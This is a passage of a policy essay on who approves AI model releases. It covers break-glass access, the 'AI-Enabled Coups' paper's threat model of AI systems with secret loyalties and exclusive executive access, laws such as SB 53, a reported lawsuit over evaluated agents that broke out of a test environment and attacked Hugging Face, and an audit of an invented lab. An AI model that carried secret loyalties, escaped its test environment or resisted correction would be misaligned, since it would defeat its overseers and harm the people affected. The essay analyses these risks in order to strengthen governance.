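Any enforced rule needs an emergency override, in case the signing software fails when a hospital depends on the model. Engineers often call this "break-glass" access. Whoever has it can change settings that normally need the approvers, so the company should cover it in the sign-off rule, alongside the thresholds, rather than leave it to the IT manual.

Suppose twelve engineers have permanent access of this kind, and each has a 1% chance a year of misusing it or having an outsider take over the account. The chance that at least one of them is compromised in a year is 11.4%. If two of the twelve have to act together, at least two must be compromised, and the chance of that is 0.6% if the causes are independent. The causes may not be independent for engineers with the same boss, so the two should come from different parts of the company.

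| Question | Weak arrangement | Stronger arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the access? | Any senior engineer, or the chief executive | Two people together, from different reporting lines |
| Who is told? | The administrators' own manager, in a monthly report | Every approver and one outside director, by an automatic message at the moment of use |
| When does it expire? | When somebody remembers to remove it | After four hours, unless two approvers extend it |
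| What does it allow? | Any change | Switching a model off, or going back to the last version the approvers signed for |

The limit on what the access allows is probably the most useful safeguard. Administrators can go back to an approved version at any hour without overriding the approvers, because this needs no new judgement about safety. If the last approved version is itself the problem, they can switch it off. Neither case requires releasing an unapproved model. The drawback is that customers may have no service until enough approvers are available, so a company that sells to hospitals would need a deputy approver on call.

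### Decisions that need many people

Even where no system enforces the approval requirement, an executive has so far needed a lot of help to release or use a model. Engineers have to move the weights, set up servers and keep the service running, and any of them can object, delay, resign or tell the board. No framework counts them as approvers, but the need for their cooperation is a check on the executive.

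In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. But employee pressure doesn't always favour caution. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. Employee pressure also fails as a check when employees see only their own small part of a project.

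The more people an executive needs to secretly use an unapproved model, the more likely it is that someone will report him. Suppose he needs 40 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing and reporting him, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 87%. If AI agents that follow instructions take over the work of 37 of them, leaving three people, the chance drops to 14%.

The agents might also refuse, but 37 copies of one model will tend to make the same choice, so together they add about as much protection as one extra person. If the model has an even chance of refusing and reporting the plan, the chance that a person or the model stops the executive is 57%. That is well below the protection the 37 people provided, and he may be able to have the model retrained.

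Agents already have some of the access this would take. Once OpenAI deploys a model internally, its staff can connect it to the company's Slack, code and infrastructure, according to IT之家. A company could keep part of the human check by reserving a few steps, such as approving a release and changing the list of keys, for people using their own devices. It could also log the instructions executives give to agents and let the approvers read them. Executives will dislike that, and some instructions will be confidential for good reasons, but an engineer given the same order would also have known about it.

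### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar took this idea much further in *AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power* (2025). Davidson, a senior research fellow at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, discusses the paper in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

The paper's starting point is that even dictators need soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy going, which spreads some power through society. AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking could remove that dependence on other people. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects would be best placed to exploit this.

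Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways the danger could grow. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. He could have AI systems built with secret loyalties, which they would pass on to the successors they helped build, perhaps eventually including systems used by a military. A few people could keep the most capable models to themselves. Stix and colleagues illustrate the third with an executive and a handful of trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their company's next model and begin to use it for their own ends.

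The paper's proposed safeguards for developers include audits for secret loyalties and rules against helping with coups, written into the documents that define how a model should behave. It also calls for security that holds up against the company's own senior executives, and for sharing capabilities and information about them with several independent groups. It recommends that governments require these measures, build up enough expertise to oversee AI projects, and buy military AI from more than one supplier.

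The paper's demand for security against executives is the most directly relevant to sign-off, because it effectively means that no boss should be able to switch off the check. Its call for sharing capabilities is harder to reconcile with sign-off. If approvers block a model's external release while executives go on using it, the approvers have helped create the exclusive access that the paper warns about. A refusal on safety grounds should therefore also limit who inside the company can use the model, and for what.

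A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup might be able to remove the safeguards first. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge this risk, but reply that no company leader can remove government oversight alone, that cheap and well-understood safeguards are harder to abolish, and that some people will think of seizing power only if they see an easy opportunity. These arguments are persuasive for safeguards that somebody outside the company controls, but less so for a signature check that the chief executive's own engineers maintain.

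The safeguards can also create dangers. A model that refuses improper orders from its developer might also refuse proper ones if its judgement is poor, which would make it harder to correct. Sharing a dangerous model with more organisations creates more places it could be stolen from. A government could use the fear of a coup to justify putting its own allies in charge of the laboratories. These objections count against particular versions of the proposals. For example, theft is less of a concern if outside groups study a model on the developer's servers without receiving the weights.

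Others may find the scenario far-fetched because it requires AI better than today's and armed forces willing to rely on it. According to the paper, militaries will probably be careful, but competition could rush them, and past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely this scenario is. But the narrower claim, that executives will need fewer people's consent as AI agents take over the work, doesn't depend on a coup.

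In a post of 14 September 2026, Sam Altman named two ways AI could go very badly: power becoming concentrated in one person or company, and humans losing control to AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). In November, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how capable models become and proof of safeguards before each new threshold. As the newspaper describes them, both principles address the loss of human control. Neither would change who at OpenAI can approve a release.

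### Copies the developer doesn't control

A signature check works only on computers that run it. Someone who downloads published weights can use the hash to confirm that the copy is genuine, but nothing makes them check the signatures or keep the filters, and the developer can't take the copy back. So for published weights, the check has to come before the upload, and the uploading system should have no way to send the weights out without passing it.

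Models on partners' servers are a less clear-cut case. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reported that a UK parliamentary committee questioned executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in October 2026. Anthropic's Lord Booth-Smith said the company would withdraw a model if a British security agency or the AI Security Institute presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said his company could halt a model's deployment or training if it controlled the model. But according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, both men cautioned that this depends on who hosts the model, since models can run on other firms' infrastructure.

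Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India showed that a partner with a copy of a model can use it without approval if the approvers have no control over that copy. A contract can require the partner to run the same signature check and obey the same order to stop. The approvals can also expire. If each one lasts 30 days and the approvers withdraw their consent on day 10, the partner's system will stop loading the model within 20 days, even if the partner's staff ignore the notice.

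The partner's administrators could still interfere with the check, because they control the machines. Some processors can keep weights encrypted until they have verified which software is running, and Tang proposes using such hardware to record safety tests. It would make interference harder, but the developer would then be relying on the chip maker as well as the partner. For the most dangerous models, a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the partner's customers use the model there, though this would be somewhat slower and would probably lose some business.

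## Checking from outside whether the rule is kept

A developer can make its partners check signatures before they load a model, but outsiders have to take its word that it does the same. Governments have started to change this by making developers publish how they manage severe risks. None of the new laws seems to require more than one person to approve a release, but they can make a company's own rule legally binding, and they protect some employees who report violations.

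### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. Signatories must assign particular people or bodies to oversee the risk, manage it, monitor it, and check that the whole process works. The executive who monitors the risk can't also run research or product development. That separation is useful, but the code doesn't require any of them to consent to a release, so a company could follow it and still leave the decision to its chief executive.

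California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and how the company reviews its risk assessments before deploying a model or using one extensively in-house. It must also cover the risk that a model used internally evades oversight, and developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use. The law lets companies choose their own approvers and doesn't require an outside audit. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the value of a major launch.

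For sign-off, the duty to follow the published framework matters most. If a company's framework requires five people to approve each release, and the company releases a model with only four signatures, it has broken the law. If the company writes instead that "senior leadership reviews the evidence", almost any decision will comply. The law therefore gives companies a reason to be vague about who approves what.

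Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, calls the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* a "watered-down version" of its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and can be penalized for breaking it. The *Preparedness Framework* has stricter terms. For example, it makes the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that the company "may" seek their input.

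The legal document makes OpenAI OpCo LLC, one of OpenAI's companies, responsible for complying with SB 53, but for approvals it only refers to Appendix B of the *Preparedness Framework*. It isn't clear whether that reference makes Appendix B legally binding. If it does, the state could perhaps enforce the SAG's reviews, but the chief executive would still make the decision.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its safety commitments by releasing GPT‑5.3‑Codex, and that SB 53 had made those commitments binding (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said its framework required the disputed safeguards only for models that could also work by themselves for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A sign-off rule that may be enforced in court should name who interprets it, and that person shouldn't be the one who wants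 the launch.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. According to the report, California's early choices, including how detailed it wants the frameworks to be, are likely to matter for years. California could ask each company to state in its framework who its approvers are, how many must agree, and who can overrule them. Publishing this would do a company little commercial harm and would make the rule harder for it to bend.

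Ziosi also notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois also requires outside audits from 2028. These audits will probably help most where a company's framework is specific. If the auditor's task is to check that a company follows its own rule, a company whose rule lets one person decide can still pass.

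Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. According to ITPro, OpenAI cites its agreements with outside evaluators as support for its promise under the accord of "independent assessments of our safety controls". An assessor could do such an assessment by testing every filter and alarm, without checking who approved the last release.

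| Text | Several approvers? | Description of governance? | Outside audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No | Yes, with four separate responsibilities | No general audit duty, though outsiders should normally help test the models |
| California, SB 53 | No | Yes | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | Yes | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| White House Accord | No | Internal controls and a board committee | Yes, but voluntary |

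Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that some members of Congress have proposed independent security audits for developers of the most powerful models. Auditors might find that a thief could copy a model's weights but miss that the chief executive can replace three of the people who must approve a release.

### Reporting a skipped approval

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A company can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company that it has broken the act or is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, as long as they have good reason to think so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

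A product engineer who discovers that somebody signed in the security lead's name may not have that kind of job. California's general whistleblower law should still help the engineer, because it covers employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of any law. This is another reason to put the sign-off rule in the published framework. Skipping a signature that the framework requires breaches SB 53, but skipping one that only an internal memo requires may not break any law.

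Elsewhere, whistleblower protection comes mostly from general laws. The EU extended its whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act in August 2026, and New York's labour law covers reports of illegal or dangerous practices. The White House Accord gives employees no legal protection.

These laws work slowly compared with a launch. An employee who loses her job may win compensation two years later, long after the model has gone on sale, and a report that arrives just after a quarterly meeting could wait almost three months before the directors see it. These delays are another reason to let staff take concerns directly to the approvers.

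### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It names both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, whose Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt releases.

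The suit is mostly about training and testing. The state says OpenAI's public models have safeguards, but that in its experiments the company "deliberately omits or removes these protections". If that is right, the decision that most needed approval was to test dangerous models in an environment they could break out of.

OpenAI also had a chance to reconsider. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July, four days before the attack began. It is not publicly known who agreed to the restart or whether the SSC had heard about the earlier problems.

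Two of the state's allegations bear more directly on sign-off. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and that it answered the attorney general's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", and no court has tested them. But if an attorney general can't readily get the records, an auditor who relies on the company's goodwill will probably do worse, so the company has to agree to the auditor's access before anything goes wrong.

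OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office to share information, which is hard to reconcile with the state's account of the subpoenas. In his statement, he didn't address who approved the tests.

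Bonta wants a court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky. Such an order could in principle require several named people to approve a dangerous test, which would go further than any of the statutes.

### Auditing an invented lab

Suppose a lab called Larkmoor publishes this rule: "No frontier model may be released without the signatures of the chief executive, the safety lead, the security lead, the general counsel and the board's safety committee." The committee consists of three outside directors, and its chair signs for it. The whole board has seven members, including the chief executive.

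An auditor reads the published rule and counts five people whose sign-off is required. She then asks for the documents that determine what those people can do, starting with their employment contracts. She finds that the chief executive can dismiss the safety lead, the security lead and the general counsel without notice and appoint their successors the same day. He can therefore replace any of them who refuses to sign with someone who will. The only other person he needs is the committee's chair, so the smallest deciding group is two.

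The committee's charter requires it to "review each release at its next quarterly meeting", so the chair signs the form weeks after customers get the model. Her signature can't delay a release, so the chief executive can release a model alone.

The last document, the leave policy, lets the chief of staff sign for any absent approver and treats anyone who hasn't answered within 24 hours as absent. The chief executive no longer has to dismiss anybody, because he can have the file sent out on Friday evening and the missing signatures added on Saturday night. The policy also covers the chief executive, so the chief of staff could release a model by himself while his boss is on holiday.

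| What the auditor has read | Who can get a release out | Smallest deciding group |
|---|---|---|
| The published rule | All five signatories | 5 |
| The employment contracts as well | Chief executive and committee chair | 2 |
| The committee's charter as well | Chief executive | 1 |
| The leave policy as well | Chief executive, or chief of staff | 1 |

The published rule hasn't changed, and Larkmoor can truthfully tell a regulator that every past release has five signatures on file. The company may not have meant to deceive anyone. The lawyers who wrote the contracts, the director who drafted the charter and the person in human resources who wrote the leave policy may never have compared their documents.

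### Repairing the rule and counting again

Larkmoor's first repair is to change the contracts so that only a majority of the board can dismiss or replace the three staff approvers. This doesn't fix the count of sign-offs, because the chief of staff can still sign for everyone who hasn't answered.

The lab then rewrites its leave policy. The board names a separate deputy for each approver, nobody may sign twice, and the lab holds the release if neither an approver nor their deputy has answered. A release now needs four people to sign: the chief executive and the three staff approvers, or their deputies.

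The lab then requires signatures from at least two of the committee's three members before the release. This should bring the number of signatories to six, but the smallest group that can decide the release is still four. Four directors are a majority of the board, and if the chief executive is one of them, they can replace the staff approvers and the committee with people who will sign.

The final fix requires five of the seven directors to agree to remove or appoint an approver or committee member. A release then needs either six willing signatories or five directors prepared to replace the unwilling ones, so the smallest group that can decide a release is again five.

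| Repairs so far | Easiest route to a release | Smallest deciding group |
|---|---|---|
| Only a board majority can replace staff approvers | Chief of staff signs for absentees | 1 |
| Separate deputies, and nobody signs twice | Four signatories, or four directors | 4 |
| Two committee members must sign beforehand | Four directors replace the people who refuse | 4 |
| Replacements take five of seven directors | Five directors replace the people who refuse | 5 |

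The auditor has to check two other routes before she accepts this answer. If four directors can amend the rule, four people are again enough to get around it, and if two administrators can load a model without the signatures, two are enough. She should also find out who the directors are, because counting people doesn't show whether they decide independently. Five people who owe their seats to the chief executive may all decide the same way.

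The repairs will make it much harder for Larkmoor to get rid of a bad security lead, since three directors can now protect her. They also give each staff approver a real veto, which none of them had before, so the lab should expect more refusals, some of them mistaken. A lab that finds this too slow can require fewer signatures for releases it can easily take back. Keeping the five signatures but restoring the old leave policy would be a worse choice.

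### What to ask for

Contracts and charters show who could decide on a release, but the auditor needs records of past decisions to find out who actually does. She should ask for all of them rather than let the company pick examples. Almost every warning sign has an innocent explanation, so she also needs to talk one-on-one with the people involved, including some who have left the company.

| Evidence | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
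|---|---|---|
| Refusals, and conditions that approvers imposed | No refusals, or conditions that the product team never met | The team fixed the problems before the vote |
| Time each approver spent on the file | Everyone signs a 300-page file within the hour | Their own staff had briefed them for a week |
| Overrides, with the written reasons | The same paragraph justifies each one | The same emergency happened twice |
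| Changes to the file after the approvers received it | A failed test moves to an appendix the night before | Someone corrected a mistake |
| Careers of people who dissented | They leave or lose their post within a year | They found better jobs |
| A rehearsed refusal | Somebody asks the deputy to sign instead | The approver seemed to be unavailable |

Reading 300 pages at two minutes a page takes ten hours. If the log shows that the general counsel had the file open for 40 minutes, she read about 20 pages or trusted the summary. But approvers who know that an auditor checks these times can leave the file open without reading it. The auditor will learn more by asking each of them separately to give the strongest argument against the last release. An approver who has read the file should be able to do this without notes.

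An auditor can easily find late changes if the company keeps every version of the file. The more important check is whether the approvers saw the change and had time to think about it. The auditor can compare the version each approver opened with the final one. If three people signed on Tuesday and the company added a new test result on Wednesday, their signatures don't cover the final version.

With departures, the numbers will be small. Suppose ten people have served as approvers or deputies, four of them refused a release at some point, and three of the ten left within a year. If all three were among the four who refused, the chance of that happening by luck is 3.3%:

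C(4, 3) / C(10, 3) = 4/120

An auditor who looks at a dozen such patterns will eventually find one by chance, so finding one is only a reason to ask questions. The dissenters may not have been forced out, since people who lose an argument about something they care about often leave because they are unhappy. Their leaving could still affect the next approver in much the same way as if they had been forced out, because the approver notices only that dissenters don't last.

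### Rehearsing a refusal

A mock file with a planted fault tests whether approvers notice a problem. To test what the company does after an approver says no, the auditor arranges for one approver to refuse a real but minor update and give a plausible reason. Only the auditor, that approver and one outside director know the refusal is a test.

For the next three days, the auditor checks whether the update stays off the servers, whether the other approvers receive the refusal in the approver's own words, and whether anyone tries to reclassify the update so that it needs no approval. She also notes who contacts the approver and what they want. A colleague may properly ask which test would change the approver's mind, but a call from the chief executive's office about the approver's "career plans" suggests pressure that the auditor would be unlikely to find in documents.

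The update should be one that customers can wait for, never a security fix. Some staff will be angry when they learn that the refusal was staged. The lab can't stage refusals often, because people will start to wonder whether each one is real, and an executive might claim to have mistaken a real refusal for a rehearsal. So the director should hold a sealed note that identifies the rehearsal, and everyone should treat a refusal as real until the director opens the note. Even a successful rehearsal shows only how the company behaves when little is at stake.

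### A record without refusals

If Larkmoor's approvers have signed for eight releases in a row, that record doesn't show whether they are careful people who were given good models to review or people who sign whatever they get.

How suspicious an auditor should be of eight releases without a refusal depends on how often approvers who do their job would refuse. Suppose they would refuse one submission in six. They would then go eight releases without a refusal 23% of the time, while approvers who sign everything would always do so. An auditor who initially thought both kinds of approver equally likely should now think it 81% likely that these approvers sign everything.

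But product teams learn what approvers want. If the team shows them early results and fixes whatever worries them, perhaps only one submission in fifty will deserve a refusal. Working approvers would then approve all eight submissions 85% of the time, so eight approvals would raise the auditor's estimate only from 50% to 54%. She therefore needs to look at the conditions approvers set as well as their refusals. If the approvers asked for a stronger filter in March and the team built it in April, the approvers influenced the release without voting against it.

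A little evidence of this kind exists for OpenAI's SSC. Its chair, Zico Kolter, kept its interventions confidential in 2025 but later described some of them under oath in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the SSC twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions. He also testified that nobody had pushed back.

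That is better evidence than silence, and it suggests that the committee does more than sign. It still leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long, and what changed before the committee approved them. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that its requests required them to give up very little.

The committee's resources are another reason for doubt. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members are all part-time directors. It calls on OpenAI to publish when the committee has used its powers, how it learns of incidents, and how many people and how much money support it. It also asks for the board resolution that defines the committee's authority, because the committee's right of approval covers "safety and security" and OpenAI hasn't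 disclosed how it interprets those words. An executive who could classify a decision as commercial might never have to ask for the committee's approval. OpenAI's first annual report on its mission, required by the restructuring agreements, would be a natural place to publish this information.

### Who picks the auditor

Outside checks depend on auditors who are willing to report what they find. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully than auditors hired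 by the factories, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

Judging whether a general counsel felt free to refuse is harder than measuring smoke, and evidence from an interview is harder to recheck. Random assignment also needs a large pool of competent people, which AI doesn't have yet. Ziosi argues that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and the report's list of contributors shows how small that field is. One of its writers now works for Anthropic and one of its advisers for OpenAI. Another writer works for Transluce, an evaluator OpenAI has brought in.

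Until the pool of auditors grows, Larkmoor could let its outside directors choose the auditor for a single term of several years, at a fee that doesn't depend on what she finds. The regulator could keep the right to recheck her work. She should send her full report to the directors, the approvers and the regulator on the same day, so that the chief executive can't ask her to soften it first. A one-page public version could give the number of refusals, conditions and overrides, and her count of the smallest group that could decide a release.
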